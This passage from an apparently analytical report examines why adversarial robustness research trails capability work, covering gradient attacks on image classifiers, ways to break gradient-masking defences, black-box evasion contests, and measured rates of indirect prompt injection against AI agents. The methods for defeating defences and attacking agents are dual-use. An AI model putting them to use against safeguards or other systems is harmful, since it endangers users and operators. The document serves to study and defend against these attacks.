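A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. If ε is 8/255 (about 0.0314) and the average weight size is 0.01, the shift in the score is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Changing a single value moves the score by only about 0.0003.

A shift of 0.96 can easily change the label. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 0.5 becomes a 62% probability that the picture shows a cat. The attack lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%.

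Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less, because about half of the changes push it up and half push it down. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or 0.017, less than a fiftieth of the shift from the attack. This helps explain why training on randomly disturbed digits gave so little protection.

No attack within the same limits can do more damage to a linear model than the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate rose to 99%.

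Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. Later evidence counts against that explanation. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version crosses many of them, and more than a path in a random direction does. Researchers disagree about why the attack works on neural networks, not about whether it works.

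The attack also takes little computation, since computing the gradient for one picture is about as much work as one training step on that picture. The free library CleverHans, described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), includes the attack as a ready-made function, so a user only has to supply the model, the picture and ε. This removes most of the need for skill, but the user still needs access to the model's internals.

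### What different attackers lack

NIST (2025) explains that researchers study white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, mainly to test systems against the worst case. Other attackers have to find a substitute for the knowledge they lack.

| Attacker | What the attacker lacks | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | A way to get the internals, unless the developer has published them | None needed once the attacker has them |
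| Query-only, sees confidence scores | The gradient | Estimating it from how the scores change |
| Query-only, sees only the final label | The gradient and the scores | Searching for the point where the label changes |
| No queries | Any feedback from the target | Attacking a similar model and hoping the result transfers |
| Physical | Exact control of the pixel values | Changes that survive different angles, distances and lighting |

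Query-based attacks are feasible because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. They are easier to carry out against some targets than others. A commercial image-recognition service will answer as many queries as a customer pays for, but senders may never learn whether a spam filter blocked their messages.

Physical attacks are feasible too. Researchers have caused errors in facial recognition with printed eyeglass frames, and in a road sign classifier with stickers on the signs. But these attacks took a lot of expertise, and a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more easily remove it.

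### Two opposite effects on the amount of research

If real attackers seldom use the published methods, companies have little reason to pay for defences, which lowers the amount of robustness work. This could help explain why robustness receives so little work. If attacks require few resources from researchers, the effect is the opposite, because papers about them are easier to produce and the number of robustness papers rises.

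The field's early growth fits the supply effect. Adversa, an AI security firm, counted 56 papers on AI security on arXiv in 2016 and more than 1,500 in 2019, according to Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*. About 65% of the papers on attacks dealt with vision. Adversa attributed this to companies' adoption of computer vision and to images being easier to attack and making a more convincing demonstration.

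The balance between attack and defence papers also bears on this question. Youqian Zhang's *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* counts 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers across 16 surveys, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals, and 4.6 to 1 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

Zhang thinks attack papers are easier to publish because an attack only has to break one system under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks without making the model much worse. That is plausible, but NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Attacks that are easy to run may also make defence papers easier to write, because a researcher can test a new defence with free software, even if a better attack later breaks it. The ratios also depend on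 which surveys Zhang chose, and one survey of black-box attacks cited 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers.

The surplus of attack papers is too small to change the comparison with capability research much. If researchers had published only as many attack papers as defence papers, Zhang's total would be 11% smaller. The same reduction in robustness papers worldwide would raise the ratio from 50 capability papers per robustness paper to 56.

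### Whether real attackers compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for weak demand. It argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. The team included researchers from universities, Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence.

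Their first case study describes how Facebook blocks spam. The system checks whether the action is automated, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. It examines the content last, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer who could fool that classifier every time would still have to pass the other checks. Rapid, repeated queries would trigger the first check, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. The case study explains the design but doesn't measure how often spam gets through.

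The second case study was a search for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites, and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 possible adversarial examples. The tricks were crude, and none appeared to need a gradient. Common ones included blurring or cropping a logo and changing the style of the company's name.

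Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain, because nobody can reliably tell from a picture how it was made. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, while a good gradient attack often makes a model confidently wrong. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, one network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A phishing page that fooled the detector that thoroughly would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

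Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These counts are probably too low, because a victim may not notice such an attack or may describe it in other words, but known cases still seem to have been rare.

The third case study was a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. Contestants could send pages to the detectors and see the scores, but not the detectors' internals. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

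| Place | Queries | Time from start of contest to last submission |
|---|---:|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 days |
| 2nd | 343 | Not given |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not given |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners were the most efficient. But the winning team had two people and finished on the last day, while third place went to one person who finished a month earlier. The winners waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but the contest shows that an attack that needs few queries can still take a lot of expertise. It also shows that black-box attacks on commercial-style detectors are feasible, so their apparent rarity comes down to the effort required and attackers' motives.

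### A literature about other targets

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% focused on attacks and 63% used image data. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious reason to evade a classifier. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% didn't mention costs.

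Realistic attackers presumably matter more at security conferences than at machine learning conferences, so the wider literature may be even less realistic. The mismatch fits the supply effect, since images are convenient for researchers to study whether or not criminals attack them.

Apruzzese and colleagues also collected earlier surveys of practitioners. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations and found that most didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. Boenisch and colleagues reported in 2021 that many developers had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues found that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about attacks on machine learning, though most lacked the knowledge to protect a system. The same year, Grosse and colleagues gave "Why do so?" as the usual answer when they asked practitioners about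 countermeasures.

The indifference could reflect ignorance or a sensible judgement about where to put effort. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that there was little reason to put adversarial examples first when many other, more common attacks already got past detectors. Computing an adversarial example also takes a criminal less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern.

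A company can make the same judgement with a simple calculation. Suppose a defence costs $500,000 a year and would prevent an attack that would cost the company $1 million. If the chance of the attack is 10% a year, the defence saves $100,000 a year on average and isn't worth buying. At 60%, it saves $600,000 and pays for itself. Demand for defences can therefore rise quickly once attacks become common, even if the attacks don't get any better.

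Practitioners who don't know about a threat can't make this calculation well. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. If that is right, the people who build models may be the least likely to ask for defences. But the sample is tiny, some participants were recruited at a 2023 cybersecurity conference, and the p-values for the two kinds of work experience were close (0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning).

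### Attacks on record since then

Attackers do try to fool models when they can profit. NIST gives the example of ID.me, which checks people's identities by face recognition and found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks or held up pictures and videos of someone else, and many hoped to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. According to US prosecutors, one man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These are adversarial inputs in the broad sense, but the attackers needed no knowledge of machine learning. NIST also lists several cases in which researchers evaded commercial malware detectors and email filters, and notes that these demonstrations didn't lead to real-world attacks.

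Surveys from 2025 and 2026 report more attacks on AI systems, especially chatbots. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. In the previous year, 32% of their organisations had faced an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 29% had faced an attack on the infrastructure behind such applications. These figures include failed attempts. Deepfakes were the most common problem, affecting 62%, but they usually target people rather than AI systems, so they create little demand for robust models.

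Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* found that 15% of respondents had had a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. These incidents most often involved prompt injection, leaked data or biased outputs. The share of respondents who named privacy as a concern fell from 73% in 2024 to 46%, while concern about adversarial misuse and agents grew. Lakera sells AI security products, so it has an interest in alarming results.

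IBM's annual studies of data breaches allow a rough comparison over time. IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. IBM (2026) put the figure at more than 20% of 602 organisations. All 602 had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the percentage for organisations in general is surely lower. Part of the rise may come from companies using more AI.

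Most of these breaches were not failures of adversarial robustness. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. Such a company would do better to fix its passwords and permissions than to pay for adversarial training. But prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of incident, averaging $5.89 million.

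Attacks like the textbook one still seem to be unusual. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an article on IBM's 2025 study, describes model evasion attacks as rare but potentially very damaging, and reports that four out of five organisations were assessing the risk. This contrasts sharply with the indifference of 2020 to 2022, although assessing a risk costs much less than defending against it.

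Forecasts of such attacks deserve caution. In 2020, Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, but Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of anything close to that share. Gartner (2026) now expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. This forecast covers security incidents in general, so it could come true without any increase in attacks on the models themselves.

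### Attacks in plain language

Chatbots and agents let many more people carry out attacks. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot, or plant an instruction for an agent to read, can write in ordinary language, without computing gradients, using special software or knowing the model's internals. These attacks are also feasible, since all 13 models in the 2026 prompt injection competition failed at least once.

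Even so, scans of the public web have found little serious use of these attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a large public archive for hidden or visible instructions aimed at AI systems. It confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, belonging to 285 of 24.8 million sites. With two smaller sources included, the total was about 15,400 instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

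Site operators themselves were responsible for 81% of the instructions in the archive, so many of the people who planted them were not attackers in the usual sense. Some wanted to protect their content from AI systems or detect automated visitors, while others wanted to improve their reputation in AI-written answers. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models, which complied with the instructions at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when given its structure as well.

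Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, after its researchers found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of malicious instructions, most of them crude. Attackers were not making wide use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected more because agents are becoming more valuable targets and cheaper to attack. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although some sites used the same templates, which suggested organised tools.

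Both scans could have missed many attacks. They began by searching for known phrases, which an attacker could avoid, and they couldn't cover private emails and documents, where a criminal may have more to gain than on a public page. The scans suggest that careless, widespread attacks are still rare and weak, but they provide little evidence about targeted ones.

Companies' spending plans suggest that demand for defences has nonetheless risen. IBM reports that more than half of breached organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools afterwards, an increase of 88% in a year. However, these organisations may not follow through, and the category includes access controls and record-keeping as well as defences for models.

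### Checking the two effects against the counts

The supply effect predicts that academic papers will multiply wherever attacks are easy to demonstrate, whether or not criminals use them. This happened with images. The number of papers on AI security grew about 27-fold between 2016 and 2019. Three years later, Apruzzese and colleagues still found very few real attacks of the kind the papers described, so demand from companies under attack can't have caused much of that growth.

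The move to chatbots is harder to interpret. Researchers need few resources to study attacks in plain language, and companies worry about these attacks, so both effects would lead to more papers. By Silva's conference counts, the group of safety papers that includes robustness grew from about 0.1% of all accepted papers in 2020 (around six papers) to almost 4% in 2025 (more than 750).

Robustness research grew much less than Silva's safety class did, because the class leaves out work on image classifiers and some of its growth comes from researchers who switched to chatbots. The class also includes work that doesn't involve an attacker.

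The ten companies with the most AI papers gave adversarial machine learning a larger share of their papers than the world as a whole did, whereas the demand effect predicts that companies will devote less of their research to the subject than universities do. This doesn't refute the demand effect, because a company's researchers may publish on a subject that its product teams ignore, but it makes it hard to argue that a lack of real attacks kept companies from studying the problem.

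Company demand also could not directly change the worldwide ratio much, because most AI papers come from universities. Even if those ten companies had published ten times as many papers on adversarial machine learning, in place of papers on other AI topics, the subject's worldwide share would have risen only from 1.8% to 2.2%. Demand could have a larger indirect effect if companies paid universities for the research or hired more graduates who specialised in it.

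Demand may matter much more within the leading AI companies, because they now sell chatbots and agents that anyone can attack by typing. Testing this would require knowing how many people worked on robustness at each company before and after 2022, and the companies have not published those figures.

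## Testing the other explanations for the gap

Weak demand for defences is one possible reason for the gap. Robustness research may also be too difficult, the drawbacks of defences may outweigh their benefits, or researchers and companies may gain more from working on capabilities. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because much of the work now goes by other names, such as red-teaming and safeguards. Each explanation leads to a prediction that can be checked against the evidence.

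### Difficult problems and broken defences

Researchers may avoid a field in which results rarely last. If so, the number of papers should have levelled off after two re-evaluations, in 2018 and 2020, showed that most published defences for image classifiers didn't work.

The strongest attacks on image classifiers use projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and brings the picture back within the allowed limits after each one. It fails if the gradient is useless, so a defence can look strong just because it spoils the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

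Suppose a defence cleans each picture before classifying it, using a step such as rounding that has no usable gradient. An adaptive attack runs the cleaning step to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. Cleaning changes the picture very little, so this gradient is accurate enough for the attack to use. If a defence relies on randomness instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

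These attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other, not counting any adversarial training that the defences added. The two defences that didn't spoil the gradient both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% against smaller changes.

Defences kept failing even after testing improved. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke every one using only well-known tools. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The sample wasn't random, because they picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period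 was worthless.

One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient stops being informative. Athalye and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) complained that the papers argued at length that their defenses didn't have this problem, when all of them did.

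Carlini gives three reasons why broken defences get published: testing a defence properly is hard, there are too few qualified reviewers, and a researcher who breaks their own defence after six months of work has nothing to publish. These reasons suggest that poor testing increases the number of papers, and that a field with strict testing would have published far fewer defences.

The number of papers did not level off either. Carlini's list grew much faster after 2019 than before. Difficulty is therefore a good explanation for slow progress but not for a shortage of papers. It may still have driven away some of the most capable researchers, which a count of papers would not show.

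### Whether language models made the problem harder

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved to language models. The problems are harder to define mostly because there are no limits on what an attacker may type and no clear test for harm. Some newer problems also give the attacker more power. For example, researchers have tried to build models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. Someone testing such a model has to search over its weights, which may be 1,000 times as numerous as the values in an input.

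The problems are harder to solve because text can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. An attacker has to swap whole words or fragments of words, which makes gradients much less useful, and Rando and colleagues describe automated search as close to random. People therefore found the strongest attacks by hand. Developers can't train against the worst attack if they can't compute it, so companies train their models against attacks they already know.

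Evaluation is harder partly because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, the filter and the judge may miss the same harmful answers, giving the defence a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same system.

The paper includes several replies to its own argument:

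- **The field has taken on the real problem.** Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel were always a simplification, and researchers could define similar toy problems for language models if they wanted to. On this view, the work looks harder because it is more realistic.
- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks.** An image classifier has to recognise cats in some pictures and not in others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
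- **Several imperfect safeguards may be enough.** Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection help users, but worry that complicated and secret systems prevent independent testing.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

The last reply has become stronger since 2025. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, the attack success rate was 17 times as high on the weakest model as on the strongest, so researchers can measure at least some differences in robustness. Rando and colleagues also acknowledge that success in prompt injection is fairly easy to define, because a tester can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. But every model in the competition failed at least once, which supports their point about the worst case.

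Their claim about automated attacks looks dated, because the AI agents that Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2026 reliably found attacks on models that had seemed robust. Developers can use such agents to test their own defences, which could make evaluation easier. A general solution may still be impossible. NIST lists a May 2026 article by Vassilev, *Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?*, that derives theoretical limits on how robust AI security can be.

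### The cost of training a robust model

Defending a model may cost so much that researchers and companies choose other work. The best-tested defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, and its cost follows from its mathematics. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L over the training pictures x and their labels y:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

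Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture, where δ is the change and no pixel value may move by more than ε:

minimise over θ: average of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by attacking each picture with several steps of projected gradient descent. It then updates the weights using the altered picture. Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary update. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 times as much computation. With the usual ten steps, a training run that would otherwise take one day takes 11.

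Other estimates differ somewhat. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-step update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, probably because an attack step can skip part of the work of updating the weights. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that adversarial training can take close to 100 times as long as ordinary training to reach the point where the model stops improving.

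Researchers soon found ways to reduce the extra computation that adversarial training requires. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) starts with ordinary training and switches to adversarial training later, which makes the process up to 2.5 times as fast without reducing accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Free!* uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, which removes most of the extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the best earlier robustness with 20% less computation by choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

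Greater efficiency doesn't remove the limit they found. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, after training on 300 million artificial pictures. They estimate that matching human performance of about 90% with the same methods would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. People don't reach 100% because the attack changes about a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

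### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations from earlier research. One is that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict for some kinds of data. The other is that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can disrupt. A faint texture might help a model recognise cats, for instance, but an attacker can easily alter it. A model that learns to ignore the texture becomes more robust but less accurate.

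In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinarily trained models of the same or similar architecture.

| Pictures and limit on the attack | Robust models | Average robust accuracy | Average ordinary accuracy | Loss of ordinary accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 |
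| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), up to 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 |

Only two robust models did better on ordinary pictures than their comparison models, both by less than half a point. For 94 of the models, Bunzel had to use a comparison model whose architecture was only similar. Restricting the comparison to exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points but slightly increases both CIFAR-10 losses. The true accuracy loss may be larger than the table shows, because some robust models used extra training data that their comparison models didn't have.

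A loss of this size can make a robust model a bad purchase. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of ordinary pictures right, and we can assume that it gets none of the attacked ones right. If f is the fraction of pictures that attackers have altered, the two models make equally many mistakes when:

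5.9 × (1 − f) = 75.3 × f

This gives f = 7.3%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is worth using only when attackers have altered more than about one picture in 14. If a mistake under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 0.8%. Few companies face attacks that often, so the loss of accuracy helps explain the weak demand for defences.

A developer can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness. A common method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's answers to a picture and its attacked version differ. Giving the penalty more weight favours robustness over ordinary accuracy. *SORA* (2026) gives the formula and uses a weight of six, as the inventors of TRADES recommended for CIFAR-10.

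Some recent methods gain robustness with less loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) concerns systems that recognise a location from a photograph. On one model, the new method raised the share of correct first guesses under attack from zero to 47.3%, and lowered the share on ordinary photographs by 4.6 percentage points. Plain adversarial training did better under attack only after losing 14.3 points on ordinary photographs. It eventually reached 56.1% under attack, so it remains the better choice for someone who cares only about attacks.

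*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model on a range of attack strengths, including no attack. A small network trained this way correctly classified 92.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 66.7% with changes of up to 4/255, and 43.5% with changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is higher than the average in Bunzel's comparison, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is about ten points lower, so some of the improvement may come from trading robustness for ordinary accuracy.

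### What cost can and can't explain

Computing costs appear to affect which problems researchers choose. Of Bunzel's 186 robust models, 156 (84%) classify CIFAR's tiny pictures, which are far cheaper to train on than ImageNet's photographs. These costs may have kept much of the field on problems of little commercial interest.

The evidence that cost reduces the number of papers is weaker. If cost were the main obstacle, attack papers should greatly outnumber defence papers, because they don't require adversarial training. The surveys Zhang examined had only 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. Cheaper training methods should also have led to a surge of research after 2019, but by ETO's counts the topic's share of AI papers fell between 2019 and 2024 in seven of the eight countries compared earlier.

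The cost explanation also applies less widely than it used to, because a company can protect a chatbot with a separate filter instead of retraining the whole model. A filter still costs money to run and may block harmless requests, but it avoids the 11-fold increase in training.

### Citations, funding and jobs

Researchers may prefer capability work because it brings them more citations, money and job offers. If so, papers on robustness should receive fewer citations than other AI papers. ETO found the opposite for AI safety as a whole, where papers from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general.

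The advantage is smaller for adversarial machine learning. The table combines ETO's 2019 to 2024 averages for adversarial machine learning and AI as a whole with those for the same years on its *AI safety* page.

| Country | Adversarial machine learning | AI safety | All AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 43.3 | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 25.9 | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 35.0 | 37.8 | 34.2 |
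| Germany | 30.6 | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| Canada | 26.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Japan | 20.7 | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| India | 11.7 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Papers on adversarial machine learning are cited more than the average AI paper in every country except Canada, though the difference is tiny in the United Kingdom and India. A researcher choosing a topic for its citations would therefore have had no reason to avoid robustness, but would have had more reason to choose other kinds of safety research.

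These averages include applied papers, which may attract fewer readers than capability papers do, so a fair test would compare robustness papers with capability papers from the same conferences and years. The figures for companies suggest that such a test could give a different result. Google's papers on adversarial machine learning average 93 citations, against 169 for its AI papers in general, and Microsoft's average 84 against 105. IBM's adversarial papers average more than its AI papers in general, at 71 against 48. A few famous papers could account for much of Google's general average, but a researcher there might reasonably expect capability work to get more attention.

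Safety research in general doesn't seem to have this problem at the leading AI companies. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the major American universities they tracked.

Funding rules may have discouraged some robustness research. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024), the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA's GARD programme did fund such research, so the exclusion may reflect a division of labour between agencies more than a lack of interest.

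The amount of grant money doesn't predict the number of papers well. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on a database of grants and events, estimates that papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the topic received only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. Companies and general grants paid for much of that work. Since a topic can grow quickly with little dedicated funding, a shortage of robustness grants can't explain much of the gap by itself.

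The evidence on products supports the incentive explanation better. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but described the subject as "futuristic". A company can advertise a more capable model to every customer, while robustness helps only when somebody attacks the model. This reasoning was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because companies that sell AI agents have to persuade customers that the agents are safe to use with their email and files.

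There is little evidence on hiring. The job advertisements that Epoch AI analysed give little indication of whether a robustness researcher would find it harder to get a job than a capability researcher. Small safety teams aren't evidence of weak incentives either, since their size is part of what the incentives are supposed to explain. Better evidence would compare pay, promotion and the number of applicants per position for the two kinds of researcher.

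### Work under other names

Researchers who once wrote about adversarial examples may now label their work red-teaming, jailbreaks or safeguards, in which case a count based on the old terms would miss it. This explanation would fail if the newer categories were too small to matter, or if they had grown while older kinds of work had not slowed.

The 2026 conference study gives a total for each safety subdomain and a yearly total for safety as a whole, which together limit how many of a subdomain's papers could have appeared in a given period. The study found only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of its 298 adversarial robustness papers appeared later. The limit is tighter for red-teaming and safeguards. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, so those two together made up at most two-thirds of the safety papers in any of those years. At most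 78 of their 485 papers therefore appeared before 2023, counting all nine safety papers from 2019 as theirs.

| Subdomain | 2019–2022 | Share of accepted papers | 2023–2026 | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial robustness | At most 114 | At most 0.7% | 184 to 298 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Red-teaming and safeguards | At most 78 | At most 0.5% | 407 to 485 | 1.0% to 1.2% |

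The share for the newer categories, red-teaming and safeguards, at least doubled. Someone who counted only papers under adversarial robustness would miss more than half of the related work from 2023 onwards.

Their growth doesn't prove that work moved from one label to another, since some of the research could be new. To find out, we need to know how much robustness research the conferences accepted before 2023, including the work on image classifiers that the study's safety class mostly left out. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) shows that 14 of the 35 papers accepted at that one safety workshop were about adversarial examples, while the study found only nine safety papers of any kind at the main conferences that year.

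Carlini wrote in early 2020 that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences. If the conferences accepted these at their usual rates of 20% to 30%, they accepted 30 to 90 in total, or about 1% to 3% of all accepted papers. This rough estimate excludes attack papers, and it would be too high if reviewers rejected defences more often than other papers.

From 2023 to 2026, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together made up 1.7% to 2.0% of accepted papers. These figures leave out most work on image classifiers. The share of conference papers on robustness may therefore have changed little since 2019, even though the study found a 25-fold rise in safety's share. We would expect this if many researchers had moved from images to language models and started using different terms.

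Evidence from narrower topics fits this account. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. Publications increased steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. The review suggests growing interest in threats to generative AI as a possible cause but does not test this, and its sample is small.

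Research on attacks against robots and other physical agents controlled by large AI models shows the opposite pattern. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) found one attack paper in 2022, one in 2023, five in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 30 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. The number of defence papers rose from none in 2022 to 27 in 2025. Many of these papers are about jailbreaks or backdoors, so a search for "adversarial examples" could easily miss them.

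One safety topic has already been absorbed into ordinary AI research. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes how reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will approve of, became part of the standard method for training chatbots. The number of papers on that method and its variants rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but people stopped regarding it as a safety topic. If companies start treating resistance to prompt injection as an ordinary part of building agents, some robustness work could disappear from safety counts in the same way.

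Relabelling can't account for most of the gap, however. The conference study's count is 2.6 times as large when it includes red-teaming and safeguards as well as adversarial robustness. If the working estimate that 1% of AI papers are about robustness missed all of that work, and the same multiplier applied to all AI papers, the ratio would fall from 50 capability papers per robustness paper to 19. The real reduction must be smaller, because the 1% already includes some work on jailbreaks and the multiplier comes from a count that left out most image research.

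### Ranking the explanations

Relabelling is the best-supported explanation for the measured gap. The newer categories are large, older topics have slowed, and the effect can be bounded. Relabelling may also explain much of the apparent decline in the United States.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that adversarial training takes more computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Both effects are well measured, and they give companies a good reason not to use robust image classifiers. They probably also explain why so much research uses tiny images. But neither the balance between attack and defence papers nor the trend after training began to require less computation suggests that these drawbacks greatly reduced the number of papers.

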